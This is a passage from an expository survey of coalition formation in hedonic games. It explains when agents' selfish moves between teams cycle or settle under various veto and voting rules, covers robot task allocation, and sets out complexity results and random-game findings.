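| {a,c}, {b} | a joins b (1 to 2) | a joins b |
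| {b,c}, {a} | b leaves (−3 to 0) | b leaves or joins a, or a joins b and c |

The veto in the last column blocks c's arrival, which the cycle needs. From {b,c},{a}, the agents can reach the partition with all three alone, the one with all three together, or {a,b},{c}. From either of the first two, they go to {a,b},{c} directly or through {a,c},{b}. They cannot return to a partition they have left, so every sequence ends at {a,b},{c}.

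Moves can go round in circles even when the receiving team can veto newcomers. Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues (2024), in *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs*, give an example in which nobody dislikes anybody. Agent a values b at 1, b values c at 1, c values a at 1, and all other values are 0. Agents a and c start together. Agent a gets nothing from c and moves to b, who does not mind. Then b moves to c, and c moves to a, which restores the original partition.

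These three agents could escape the cycle, so convergence is possible but not inevitable. At each step the lone agent would also gain by joining the other two, who would not object. All three would then stay together, since each would have the one teammate it values. If the two possible moves are equally likely at each step, the process ends after two moves on average.

### What a move does to everyone else

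When an agent moves, the change in total utility is the sum of the mover's gain, its new teammates' gains or losses, and its old teammates' gains or losses. Only the mover's gain is sure to be positive. In the first cycle, c's arrival raises the total from 4 to 6. Agent b then gains 1 by leaving, but a loses 2 and c loses 3, so the total falls to 2. When a follows b, the total returns to 4.

In a symmetric additively separable game, any two agents value each other equally, so v(i,j) = v(j,i). Let Φ be the sum of v(i,j) over all pairs of agents who are in the same team. If agent i moves from team C to team D, only the pairs that include i change, and therefore

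Φ(after) − Φ(before) = [sum of v(i,j) over j in D] − [sum of v(i,j) over i's teammates j in C].

The first bracket is i's utility in the new team, and the second is i's utility in the old one. Φ rises by exactly the mover's gain, so it is an exact potential, like total profit under Fair Value pay. Every sequence of improving moves therefore ends in a Nash stable partition, even if nobody has a veto. Bogomolnaia and Jackson used symmetry in this way to show that such games always have a Nash stable partition. Total utility is 2Φ, because each pair's value counts once for each partner.

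The proof fails without symmetry because what the others gain or lose can then no longer be inferred from the mover's gain. If c disliked b as much as b dislikes c, c would get 1 − 3 = −2 by joining a and b, so it would stay alone. The partition {a,b},{c} would then be Nash stable, with Φ at its maximum of 2.

Moves can go round in circles even when liking is always mutual. Suppose a values b at 2 and c at 1, b values c at 2 and a at 1, and c values a at 2 and b at 1. Everyone likes everyone, but a can leave c for b, then b can leave a for c, and then c can leave b for a.

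A symmetric game can be drawn as a network in which the weight of each line is the value of that partnership, as in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015). Φ is then the total weight of the lines inside teams. Consent rules only remove moves, so every move that remains under a veto or vote still raises Φ. Under one rule in that paper, a team admits a newcomer only if the weights of the newcomer's lines to the members add up to at least zero. This does not change which partitions are stable, because an agent that fails the test would have negative utility in the team and would do better alone.

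The argument also extends beyond pairs. In *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018), any set of agents can have a weight, and an agent's utility is the total weight of the sets within its team that include it. For example, a string quartet could have a value that requires all four players. The potential is the total weight of all sets that lie within a single team, and it again rises by the mover's gain.

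If both the team an agent leaves and the team it joins can veto a move, the moves eventually stop whatever the agents' preferences, because no move can hurt anyone. Zech and Bullinger show that there may still be exponentially many moves first. A veto for the receiving team alone protects the new teammates but not the old ones. In the cycle of Fanelli and colleagues, each move hurts the old teammate.

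If all agents rank teams by the same list, moves settle down as long as the receiving team can veto newcomers. Agents share such a ranking when every team splits its earnings equally and each agent wants the highest pay per head. Brandt and colleagues note that a potential argument from earlier work on such games also covers moves by single agents. The mover's new team must pay each member more than the mover's old team did, and no less than the receiving team paid before the move. The teammates left behind may lose pay, but they were already earning less than the new team pays. So if all the agents' pay is listed from highest to lowest, the first entry to change always goes up. The strong and the weak worker who chased each other between two companies under equal shares would therefore stop if the strong one could refuse to share a company.

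### When only the size of the team matters

In an anonymous game, agents care about how many teammates they have but not who those teammates are. Two agents are enough for a cycle if nobody can veto a move. If one wants to be alone and the other wants company, the second keeps joining the first, who keeps leaving.

Brandt and colleagues prove that moves always end when the receiving team can veto them and preferences are naturally single-peaked. Under such preferences, each agent has an ideal team size and, on either side of it, never prefers a size further away to a nearer one. The proof shows that a cycle of moves would lead to a contradiction.

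1. Let C be the smallest team that any agent leaves during the cycle, and let d be an agent who leaves it. The group that remains is smaller than C, so nobody leaves it.
2. The cycle must eventually restore C, so some agent x has to join the remaining group. This brings it back to the size of C.
3. Agent x came from a team of some larger size L. It cannot have left a team smaller than C, and it would gain nothing by moving between teams of equal size.
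4. Agent x therefore prefers the size of C to L. Since its preferences have a single peak, any size between two sizes that it prefers to L is also better than L.
5. From then on, x's team is always either smaller than C or of a size that x prefers to L. Agent x would not move to a team of size L or more, and it would veto a newcomer who brought its own team up to L.
6. But x was in a team of size L during the cycle and has to return to one, which is a contradiction.

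If no agent is indifferent between two sizes, the process takes at most on the order of n³ moves. Brandt and colleagues show that agents can make at most n² moves to a larger team in total. Each of these moves raises the number of pairs of agents who share a team by at most n − 1, and each move to a smaller team lowers it by at least one, so there can be at most on the order of n³ moves to smaller teams.

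Seven agents with less regular preferences can cycle despite the veto. In an example by Brandt and colleagues, agent 1 ranks team sizes 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 from best to worst, and agent 2 ranks them 5, 3, 2, 1, 4. Agents 1 and 2 start as a pair. Agents 3 and 4 start as another pair and would welcome a third member. Agents 5, 6 and 7 start as a team of three and would prefer to be four, or better still five.

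The cycle starts from the partition {1,2},{3,4},{5,6,7}. Agent 2 leaves agent 1 to join 3 and 4. Agent 1 then joins 5, 6 and 7, and agent 2 follows, making a team of five. Agent 1 prefers a team of three, so it leaves to join 3 and 4. Agent 2 is now in a team of four, its least favourite of these sizes, so it goes off alone. Agent 1 then joins it, which restores the starting partition. Agent 1's preferences are not naturally single-peaked, because its ideal size is two but it prefers five to four. The game does have a stable partition, {1},{3,5,6},{2,4,7}, but agents who start all alone or all together can end up in the cycle instead.

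With more agents, there may be no individually stable partition at all. The smallest known example was Bogomolnaia and Jackson's game with 63 agents, until Brandt and colleagues found one with 15. They conjecture that no smaller one exists. In any stable partition of their game, eleven agents would have to be in one team and two others in a second. The remaining two agents would keep moving between these teams, a team of their own and being alone, much as agents 1 and 2 do in the smaller game.

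### When the mix of types matters

In a hedonic diversity game, each agent is either red or blue and cares only about the share of reds in its team. Brandt and colleagues cite a proof by Boehmer and Elkind that every such game has an individually stable partition. But they found games in which the agents' moves never converge, although Boehmer and Elkind's simulations had suggested that they would.

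One of these games has ten agents, of whom only a red agent r and a blue agent b ever move. The other eight form three teams: two reds, one red with three blues, and two blues. From best to worst, r ranks the possible shares of reds in its team 3/4, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1, and b ranks them 1/4, 1/5, 3/4, 2/3, 0. Both start in the team with the two reds, making its share of reds 3/4.

| Move | Share of reds for the mover, before and after |
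|---|---|
| b joins the red and three blues | 3/4 to 1/5 |
| r joins the two blues | 1 to 1/3 |
| b follows r | 1/5 to 1/4 |
| r joins the red and three blues | 1/4 to 2/5 |
| b joins the two reds | 0 to 2/3 |
| r follows b | 2/5 to 3/4 |

The receiving team agrees each time, and no other move is ever possible. A coordinator who chose the order of moves therefore could not help the agents reach a stable partition, although one exists.

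Brandt and colleagues identify four conditions that guarantee convergence within O(n⁵) moves. They are that preferences are naturally single-peaked, no agent is indifferent between two shares, everyone starts alone, and an agent who wants a team made up only of its own colour goes off alone instead of joining others of that colour. The agents may cycle if even one condition fails.

Convergence is much easier to guarantee if all agents want the same thing. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, study agents of two or more types who choose among locations, with no vetoes. Either all of them want as small a share of their own type as possible, like bakers who would rather be near millers than near other bakers, or all of them want as large a share as possible. Suppose n(s) agents are at location s, and n(s,t) of them are of type t. The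 potential is the sum over all locations of

log [ n(s)! / (n(s,1)! × n(s,2)! × … ) ],

which is the logarithm of the number of different colour patterns that the agents at s could make if they stood in a line. The more even the mix, the larger this number is. When an agent moves, most of the factorials cancel, and the potential changes by

log (share of its own type before the move / share of its own type after the move).

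It therefore rises with every move if agents want a smaller share and falls with every move if they want a larger one.

In an example by Alimi and colleagues, one location has five bakers and seven millers, and the other has three of each. A baker who moves from the second location to the first reduces the share of bakers around it from 1/2 to 6/13, and the potential rises by log(13/12). With q types, every sequence of improving moves ends within O(n³ log q) moves. This remains true if some agents can use only certain locations, which settles a question that earlier work on bakers and millers had left open.

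The result depends on everyone wanting the same thing. If a red agent wants to be with a blue one, but the blue one wants to be alone or with its own kind, the red agent will chase the blue one forever.

### Stable partitions that agents cannot reach

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the average of its values for the members of its team, with its value for itself set to 0. Using averages instead of sums can keep agents from reaching a stable partition. Take again the three agents who each value one other at 1, with a valuing b, b valuing c and c valuing a. With sums, a lone agent can join the other two and end the cycle, but averages prevent this. When a and c are together, c refuses to let b join, because c's utility would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The grand coalition is still stable, since anyone who left it would drop from 1/3 to 0, but the agents never reach it unless they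 start there.

Brandt and colleagues describe a starker case, in which agents only approve or disapprove of teams. Agent 1 approves only of being in a pair with 2, agent 2 of a pair with 3, and agent 3 of a pair with 1. The only stable partition is the grand coalition, with all three agents together. None of them approves of it, but none has a reason to leave, because they don't approve of being alone either. From any other start, the agents cycle through the three pairs forever.

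Symmetric values do not guarantee that fractional games settle down, because a newcomer changes the average for every member, including how much their existing friendships count. Brandt and colleagues used a computer to find a symmetric game of 15 agents with no individually stable partition. The agents form five groups of three, arranged in a ring. Each agent likes the members of its own group and the two neighbouring groups, and dislikes everyone else so much that it would never share a team with them. If groups 5 and 1 are together and the others are separate, the members of group 1 leave one after another to join group 2. Groups 1 and 2 are then together and the others separate, which is the original situation moved one place along the ring.

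Convergence is certain in a simpler symmetric game, where agents value each other at 1 if they are friends and 0 if they are not, and everyone starts alone. Members of a team never admit an agent who is not friends with all of them, because that would lower someone's average. In a team of k mutual friends, each has a utility of (k − 1)/k, so agents only move to make a larger team than the one they left. Each move therefore increases the number of pairs of friends who share a team. There are at most n(n − 1)/2 such pairs among n agents, so the process ends within that many moves. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether it always ends from other starting points.

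If friendship is never mutual, as when people admire others who do not admire them, agents who start alone are certain to settle only if admiration never runs in a circle. If it does, a pair can form and keep moving around the circle, as happens with a, b and c.

### When teammates must be connected

Fanelli and colleagues place the agents on a network and require the members of each team to be connected to one another through teammates. If an agent's departure breaks the connection, the rest of its old team splits into connected pieces. The team an agent wants to join can veto the move.

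The comparison covers four kinds of preferences, each narrower than the one before. In the first, agents can have any preferences. In the second, they never prefer being alone to being in a team. In the third, they never mind a team getting larger. In the fourth, they value only their direct neighbours and assign them no negative values.

| Network | Any preferences | Never prefer being alone | Never mind a larger team | Value only neighbours |
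|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | may cycle | always ends | always ends | always ends |
| Path | may cycle | may cycle | always ends | always ends |
| Tree | may cycle | may cycle | may cycle | always ends |
| Network with a loop | may cycle | may cycle | may cycle | may cycle |

On a star network, every agent except the hub is linked only to the hub, so there can be only one team with more than one member, and the hub is in it. If nobody prefers being alone, the outer agents never leave this team of their own accord. Since the hub can also veto newcomers, its utility never falls, and it rises each time the hub moves. The hub can therefore move only finitely many times, and between its moves the team can only grow.

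On a path, each team is an unbroken stretch of neighbours. If nobody minds a larger team, the moves always end. The number of teams never rises, so it would have to stay constant throughout a cycle of moves. At some point in the cycle, the agent at the right-hand end of a team would cross into the next team. Fanelli and colleagues show that this agent can return only after the agent at the right-hand end of that next team has crossed into the one beyond, and so on along the path. The last team has no team to its right, so the first agent can never return and the moves cannot cycle. Under the weaker assumption that agents never prefer being alone, the moves still always end when there are at most three teams at the start, but they can cycle when there are four.

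The three agents who each value one other agent form the simplest network with a loop, and they cycle even under the narrowest preferences in the table. On a tree, an individually stable partition exists for any preferences, so "may cycle" in the first three rows means that agents may fail to reach a stable partition even though one exists.

### Robots that prefer small teams

Engineers can give robots preferences that make selfish moves converge. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) describes one such method, GRAPE, which divides many robots among a smaller number of tasks. Each robot takes on at most one task. Its utility depends on the task and on how many robots share it, and it never prefers sharing a given task with more robots to sharing it with fewer. Robots may differ in which tasks they prefer, for instance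 because they are closer to some than to others.

Such preferences can arise when robots split a task's reward equally and the reward grows more and more slowly as robots join. Each robot's share then falls with every newcomer, even though the total reward rises. Jang and colleagues let robots move without anyone's consent so that each robot only has to announce its decision rather than negotiate.

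To prove convergence, they add the robots one at a time. Suppose the robots already at work are in a Nash stable partition when a new one arrives and picks the task it likes best. One of the robots at that task may now find it too crowded and leave for another task, where the same may happen again. Throughout, every task has its original number of robots except for one task, which has one extra. A robot that has moved chose its task when that task had the extra robot, so it will not leave if the task gets an extra robot again. Each robot therefore moves at most once before the partition is stable again. Adding n robots in this way takes at most

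1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

moves, or 51,360 for 320 robots. In simulations with up to 320 robots and 20 tasks, where all the robots could move from the start, they needed far fewer.

The bound does not hold for every order of moves. Games of this form are known as congestion games with player-specific costs. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* (Ackermann and Röglin, 2008) describes a family of them in which players can cycle even if they always choose their best option. This can happen with just three robots and three tasks. Robot X can do task A or B, Y can do B or C, and Z can do C or A. Each robot's preferences, from best to worst, are to do its first-listed task alone, do its second alone, share its second, and share its first.

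Suppose robots X and Z start on A, and Y starts on B. X moves to B to get away from Z. Z is now alone on A but prefers C, which is free, so it moves there. Y leaves B, which it shares with X, and joins Z on C. X returns to A, which is free. Z leaves C for A, and Y goes back to B. The robots are back where they started, although each prefers smaller teams.

At each step of this cycle another robot also wants to move, and if it went first the robots would settle. If the next robot to move is chosen at random, the robots in any game of this kind eventually settle with probability one, because every state has a fairly short path to a stable assignment. But Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in some games the expected number of random moves grows faster than any polynomial. GRAPE's robots use random numbers to decide which of several simultaneous decisions counts. This makes an endless cycle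 unlikely, but the bound of n(n + 1)/2 is proven only for robots that join one by one. The order would matter much less if each task were equally costly for every robot, because any sequence of best choices would then end after at most n²m moves, where m is the number of tasks.

With GRAPE, every Nash stable partition also achieves at least half of the highest possible total utility, provided that an extra robot never lowers the total utility of the team it joins. To see why, suppose that each robot stays where it is and a copy of it joins the task it would have in the best assignment, unless the robot is already there. The total is then at least the optimum, because extra robots never lower a team's total. The original robots get no more than before, since their teams have only become more crowded. Each copy gets no more than its robot would get by moving to that task in the stable partition,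 and stability means that this is no more than the robot already gets. The total with copies, and therefore the optimum, is at most twice the total of the stable partition.

In simulations with 12 robots and three tasks, the results were close to the optimum in almost all of the 100 cases run for each of two types of task. Searching for the optimum is impractical in larger problems, so Jang and colleagues calculate a lower bound from the stable partition. On average, this bound was above 60 to 70% of the optimum.

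A task that needs at least five robots does not fit these preferences, because the first four would earn nothing and would prefer a larger group. Jang and colleagues solve this by giving the robots an artificially high utility for any task that is still short of its minimum. The robots then fill those tasks first, provided there are enough robots to meet all the minimums. This solution is available only to a designer who can set the agents' preferences.

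Newer work on robot teams often drops selfish preferences. In *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Bezerra, dos Santos and Park (2024) train robots by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. All the robots receive the same reward whenever any of them completes a task, so they have no conflicting interests. A task that needs k robots earns k², which keeps them from favouring the easy ones. Each robot sees only its surroundings, tells nearby robots which path it intends to take, and reconsiders its task at every step.

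In simulations, these robots did better than a market-based method for forming teams, and the approach worked with up to 1,000 robots. This evidence does not include a proof that the robots settle. New tasks keep appearing as old ones disappear, so the robots have no final partition to reach. How much they get done while their teams keep changing matters more.

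## How long does settling take, and can it be predicted?

A potential function guarantees that agents eventually stop moving, but only by ensuring that no partition recurs, and 20 agents have about 52 trillion possible partitions. Some processes have much lower bounds. For example, n robots that join one at a time take at most n(n + 1)/2 moves to settle.

Three questions are separate: how many moves the agents make, how long a computer would need to find a stable partition by any method, and how hard it is to tell in advance whether the moves will end. Under the double veto, for example, moves always end, so predicting whether they will is trivial, and in additively separable games a computer can find a stable partition quickly. Yet the agents may take extremely long to reach one.

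A method counts as fast, or polynomial, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Three labels describe problems that seem to have no fast method:

- *NP-hard*: a fast method would also solve every yes-or-no problem in which a yes is quick to check, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists.
- *coNP-hard*: a fast method would also solve every yes-or-no problem in which a no is quick to check.
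- *PLS-complete*: the problem is among the hardest searches for a solution that no small change improves, where each single improvement is quick to find.

### Stable partitions that are hard to find

In symmetric games, the potential Φ (the total value of the partnerships inside teams) guarantees that a Nash stable partition exists. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, by Gairing and Savani, shows that finding such a partition is still PLS-complete.

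The proof starts from party affiliation games, which were already known to be PLS-complete. In these games, each player must join one of two parties, and its utility is the sum of its values for the others in its party. Hedonic games allow any number of teams, which can make the problem trivial. For instance, if all agents dislike one another, each can stay alone. Gairing and Savani therefore add two agents who force the others into two teams.

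1. Each original agent and each added agent value each other at W, which is larger than all the original values added together, ignoring their signs. Every original agent therefore wants to be with one of the added agents.
2. The two added agents value each other at −M, where M is larger than n × W, so they never share a team.
3. Both added agents are worth the same W, so an original agent's choice between their teams depends only on the original values.

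Each Nash stable partition of the enlarged game is therefore a stable choice of parties in the original game, so a fast method for finding such a partition would also find such a choice.

If PLS-complete problems are as hard as they seem, no easily computed rule for choosing the next mover always leads to a stable partition in polynomially many moves. With such a rule, a computer could find a stable partition in polynomial time by simulating the agents.

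The hard cases arise only when some values are enormously larger than others. If all values are whole numbers, each move raises Φ by at least 1. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so if their values lie between −10 and 10, Φ can rise by at most 12,250, and the agents settle within 12,250 moves.

The problem can stay hard even when there are limits on who can team up. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) shows that it remains PLS-complete on a star network, where every team of two or more must include the hub.

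### How consent rules change the time needed

In symmetric games, agents settle under any consent rule, but the rule affects how hard it is to find a stable partition. In the table, "hard" means PLS-complete, and "fast" means that agents who start alone can reach a stable partition in polynomially many moves. "Open" marks cases that Gairing and Savani did not resolve.

| Rule for leaving a team | Anyone may enter | Any member can refuse entry | Members vote on entry |
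|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may leave | hard | hard | hard |
| Any member can refuse | fast | fast | fast |
| Members vote | open | fast | fast if both thresholds are at least one half and one is higher |
| Members' values for the leaver must add up to zero or less | hard | fast | open |

Letting teammates veto departures speeds up settling, but letting them veto entry does not by itself. Because values are symmetric, an agent that joins a team with someone it likes is liked back. Each can then stop the other from leaving, so neither moves again. If agents join only teams in which they like somebody, each moves at most twice, once to go off alone and once to join a team, so n agents settle within 2n moves.

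Agents settle even faster when they all start alone, any team member can veto a newcomer, and members vote on whether a teammate may leave. No team ever contains two agents who dislike each other, so nobody votes to let a teammate leave, and each agent moves at most once.

A computer can sometimes find a stable partition quickly without simulating the agents' moves. If at most two teams may form and members can refuse entry, Gairing and Savani do this by computing a minimum cut, which divides a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight.

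### Predicting whether moves will end

Without symmetry, moves may go on forever. Brandt and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell, for a given game and starting partition, whether some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition (possible convergence) and whether every sequence does (necessary convergence). They proved that the first problem is NP-hard and the second coNP-hard when receiving teams can veto newcomers. They proved this separately for anonymous games, diversity games, fractional games, and games in which agents only approve or disapprove of teams.

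Zech and Bullinger replace such separate proofs with two general theorems, which cover additively separable games, fractional games, and a variant of fractional games in which agents leave themselves out of the average. The theorems apply to every voting rule with quotas q(in) and q(out). They also apply to other consent rules that depend only on how the move changes the utilities of those involved, as long as a permitted move stays permitted when the gains are larger.

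- If a class contains even one game and starting partition from which the agents can never settle, deciding possible convergence is NP-hard for that class.
- If a class contains even one game in which the agents may move forever, but would be certain to settle without a particular agent who starts alone, deciding necessary convergence is coNP-hard for that class.

When nobody has a veto, a runner who wants to be alone and a chaser who wants to be with the runner meet both conditions, because without the chaser the runner has no reason to move. More generally, a single game with no stable partition is enough for both theorems. Its agents never settle, even if they all start alone. Removing agents one at a time from that start eventually leaves a game that is certain to settle, and the last agent removed is the one the second theorem requires.

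### An exact-cover puzzle inside a game

Zech and Bullinger prove both theorems by building a game from exact cover, an NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether, in a given collection of three-element sets, some of the sets together contain every element exactly once. For the elements 1 to 6 and the sets X = {1,2,3}, Y = {2,3,4} and Z = {4,5,6}, the answer is yes, because X and Z together contain each element once. The game for necessary convergence works as follows.

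1. Each element and each set has its own agent. The set agents for X, Y and Z start in a team with an agent called the host.
2. Two other agents, the collectors, start alone. There are two because an exact cover of six elements needs two sets. Element agents can join either collector.
3. A set agent leaves the host only to join a collector whose team contains exactly the three elements of its set. That team then never changes again.
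4. A guard starts in a pair with the chaser, who values the guard too highly to leave. The guard would like to join the host but dislikes set agents, so it moves only after two of the three have left.

If elements 1, 2 and 3 join one collector and 4, 5 and 6 join the other, X and Z leave the host. The guard then joins the host, leaving the chaser alone, and the chaser pursues the runner forever. If elements 2, 3 and 4 gather first, Y leaves the host, but no set matches the remaining elements 1, 5 and 6. The guard then stays where it is, and all moves eventually stop.

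The agents can therefore keep moving forever if and only if an exact cover exists. A fast method for checking whether every sequence of moves ends would also be a fast method for checking whether an exact cover exists.

For possible convergence, the agents released by the guards end a cycle instead of starting one. The game contains a group of agents who can never settle among themselves, and one guarded agent for each team in their starting partition. Once released, each guarded agent can join its corresponding team, and the team's members value it so much that they never leave. The moves can therefore end if and only if an exact cover exists.

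### Even a 99% vote is not enough

Zech and Bullinger then apply the theorems to all voting rules. If either quota is below 1, possible convergence is NP-hard and necessary convergence is coNP-hard in all three classes. If both quotas are 1 (the double veto), possible and necessary convergence are both guaranteed.

The cycles behind this result show why a demanding vote is weaker than a veto. When members of the old team can veto a departure and a newcomer needs 99% of the votes in the new team, Zech and Bullinger's construction uses 203 agents in two teams. Two never move, and the other 201 can be pictured in a circle. Each of the 201 strongly dislikes one agent roughly opposite, likes 99 others and is indifferent to the rest.

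At every step, exactly one agent shares a team with the agent it dislikes and wants to move to the other team. Nobody in its old team objects. In the new team, 99 members vote to admit it and one votes against, which just meets the quota. The outvoted member now shares a team with the agent it dislikes, so it moves next. This pattern repeats forever around the circle. If a single member could veto a move, the first move would be blocked and the cycle would never start.

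### Short paths and long detours under the double veto

The double veto guarantees that agents will settle, but not that they will settle quickly. For additively separable games in which every agent starts alone, Zech and Bullinger prove that if the agents can reach a given stable partition, they can reach it in exactly n − k moves, where n is the number of agents and k is the number of teams in the partition. For example, if 100 agents can reach a stable partition of 12 teams, they can do so in 88 moves.

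The proof first shows that each final team contains exactly one agent who has never moved. Whenever such an agent has teammates, at least one of them likes it and blocks it from leaving, so it can make its first move only while alone, and its old team then disappears. Agents who have moved are never alone again, because each joined a team for a positive utility and the double veto never lets anyone's utility fall. So if there are k final teams, k agents never move and the other n − k do.

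The shorter sequence keeps only the last move of each agent who moved, in the original order. Each of them now goes straight from being alone to its final team. Every such move is permitted, for three reasons:

- The agent leaves nobody behind, so nobody can object to its departure.
- The team it joins contains only agents who were also there when it joined in the original sequence. None of them objected then, and in an additively separable game their opinion of a newcomer does not depend on who else is present.
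- Some agents who were in the team originally may be missing, because they moved on later. The mover did not veto their departure, so it did not value them positively, and their absence cannot make the team less attractive.

This path is easy to write down only if you already know where the agents will end up, and finding that out may require a very long sequence of moves. Zech and Bullinger construct games in which the agents can make at least 2^(k−2) moves before they settle in k teams. With 231 agents and 21 final teams, the agents can make at least 524,288 moves to reach a partition they could have reached in 210.

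These games work like a binary counter. The agents who move belong to numbered groups, and members of lower groups very highly value members of higher groups, who are indifferent to them. The lower groups go through all their moves and gather in one team. Then the next group spreads out over other teams, which draws the lower groups to those teams, and the lower groups repeat all their moves. Each additional group therefore at least doubles the number of moves. Weaker consent rules permit all the same moves, so settling can take just as long under them.

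One-sided liking makes such long sequences possible. If an agent joins someone who is not indifferent to it, that person must like it, or they would have refused, and the two then keep each other from leaving. If s of the n agents like somebody who is indifferent to them, Zech and Bullinger can order the moves so that there are at most s^s + n. With 100 agents, three of them in this position, that is at most 127 moves.

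An earlier algorithm quickly finds a partition that is stable under the double veto, but it may leave some agents worse off than they would be alone. Agents who start alone always avoid this through their own moves, but whether a fast method can always avoid it is an open problem. From other starting partitions, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the agents' moves can lead to a stable partition that leaves no agent worse off than alone.

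### What happens in typical games

NP-hardness means that no fast method is likely to work for every game in a class. It does not show that most games are hard, and the exact-cover games have preferences designed to encode a puzzle. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) instead studies what happens as the number of agents grows in additively separable games where each agent's value for each other agent is an independent random draw.

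If teammates can veto a departure, a stable partition almost certainly exists. When positive values are possible, the grand coalition is usually stable, because almost every agent has at least one teammate who wants it to stay. If positive and negative values are equally likely, the chance that every agent has such a teammate is already 98% with ten agents. If no value is ever positive, the partition in which every agent is alone is stable.

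If nobody has a veto, stability depends on the average value. When values are spread evenly over a range whose average is above zero, the grand coalition becomes almost certain to be Nash stable as the group grows, because each agent's likes eventually outweigh its dislikes. The group may need to be large, though. If values are spread evenly between −0.8 and 1, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of 100 agents would rather be alone, but almost no chance of this with 1,000. When values are spread evenly around zero, the probability that any Nash stable partition exists tends to zero.

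With values spread evenly between −1 and 1, individually stable partitions almost certainly exist, and Bullinger and Kraiczy give a fast algorithm that finds one. It divides the agents into 20 pools and, within each pool, forms small groups whose members all value one another at 1/2 or more. It then merges one group from each pool into a team, checking that the members do not dislike the others too much, and places the remaining agents in teams where they have positive utility. Nobody wants to be alone, because everyone in a small group likes the rest of it. The teams are large enough that at least one member almost certainly objects to any given outsider. Their size grows only with the logarithm of n, so they are much smaller than the grand coalition.

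The algorithm assigns agents to teams centrally, so it does not show that they would reach those teams through their own moves. Boehmer and colleagues simulated such moves. Every agent started alone, and each move was chosen at random from those that would benefit the agent making it. When no agent could veto another's move, none of 100 games with 50 agents and evenly spread values settled within 100,000 moves. This fits the result that such games rarely have a Nash stable partition, although failing to settle within that limit does not prove that none existed.

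Boehmer and colleagues also tried games in which agents largely agree on who is a good teammate. Only 3 of 100 such games settled with 50 agents, and 13 of 100 with 25 agents. Those 13 took about 100 moves on average, so lack of time probably doesn't explain why the other 87 didn't settle. By contrast, random games typically settled quickly when teams could veto newcomers.

In random games, a veto on entry seems to matter far more than the worst-case results suggest, since those results class both cases, with and without a veto, as hard. But real preferences are not independent random draws, and simulations can miss cycles that occur only under particular arrangements of preferences, as they did with diversity games.

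## What changes when a whole group can leave together?

Ann and Carol, the colleagues who wanted to work together but could not bear each other's partners, were stuck as long as only one person could move at a time. If they can leave together, they form their own pair. Group moves also let agents start a project that nobody could begin alone. But they give agents more ways to break up any partition, so agents who would settle if they moved one at a time may keep moving if they can leave in groups.

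Each agent's payoff again depends only on its own team. A group blocks the current partition if all its members would be strictly better off by forming a team together. The group then forms that team, and the process repeats until no group blocks the partition, which is then in the core. When an agent joins an existing team, the enlarged team counts as the blocking group, so the newcomer and every existing member must gain.

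This definition leaves open what happens to the agents left behind. They may stay together, or their old team may dissolve and leave each of them alone. In *Non-convergence to stability in coalition formation games*, Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2020) assume that the team dissolves. They follow Hart and Kurz's argument that a team is an agreement among all its members, which lapses when any of them withdraws.

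When a group leaves together, what happens to the people left behind can affect whether agents reach a stable outcome. In a marriage market, each man can pair up with a woman or stay single. Suppose a man and a woman leave their partners for each other. Roth and Vande Vate proved that if the abandoned partners become single, some sequence of moves leads from any matching to a stable one. In a variant that Knuth proposed, the abandoned partners pair up with each other. Bonifacio and colleagues cite a counterexample by Tamura for this variant, in which agents can get caught among 16 matchings and never reach any of the five stable ones.

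### Three agents who keep changing partners

Aziz and Savani's three agents, here called a, b and c, all like pairs best and a team of three least. Agent a prefers b as a partner, b prefers c, and c prefers a.

| Current partition | Blocking group | Why both members gain |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {c} | {b,c} | b prefers c to a, and c is alone |
| {b,c}, {a} | {a,c} | c prefers a to b, and a is alone |
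| {a,c}, {b} | {a,b} | a prefers b to c, and b is alone |

Only one group blocks at each step, so a coordinator could not end the cycle by choosing the order of moves.

Now suppose each agent ranks the trio between its two possible pairs. The trio is then in the core, because in any pair that might leave, one member would be with its less preferred partner. But agents who start as a pair and a single never form the trio, because one member of the pair is always with its favourite partner and refuses to let the third agent in. If all three start alone, and each of the three pairs and the trio is equally likely to form first, they have a one in four chance of forming the trio and otherwise change partners forever.

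Bonifacio and colleagues compare such games to the aftermath of an election in which any two of three left-wing parties could form a government. A government of all three would last, but each party is unwilling to govern with one of the others, and the country may have to hold another election. If every party ranked the three-party government first, they could form it at any point and would never leave it.

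### Why a common ranking ends the moves

The cycle depends on the agents disagreeing about which pair is best. Suppose instead that every member of a team S receives the same value w(S), as when a team splits its earnings equally. The earlier argument for single moves then also covers groups. When a group T blocks, its members were all receiving less than w(T), and so were the teammates they leave behind, because teammates receive the same payoff. Agents who were receiving w(T) or more therefore keep their payoffs, and the members of T now receive w(T). In the list of all payoffs from highest to lowest, the first entry to change goes up, so no partition can recur and the moves must end.

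The proof holds whatever happens to the agents left behind. In the example of three workers, where any pair could earn 90 euros, the worker left out could always offer one of the others a better deal. If pairs must split the money equally, the outsider can offer only the same 45 euros, so the first pair to form stays together.

The order of moves affects how quickly the agents settle. In *Hedonic Coalition Formation in Networks*, Hoefer, Vaz and Wagner note that if the most valuable blocking group always forms next, nothing can later break it up, so n agents settle within n moves. If the next group is chosen at random and there are m possible teams, the expected number of moves is at most mn. For 50 agents who can form only pairs, m is 1,225, so the bounds are 50 and 61,250 moves.

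### Stable partitions that groups cannot reach

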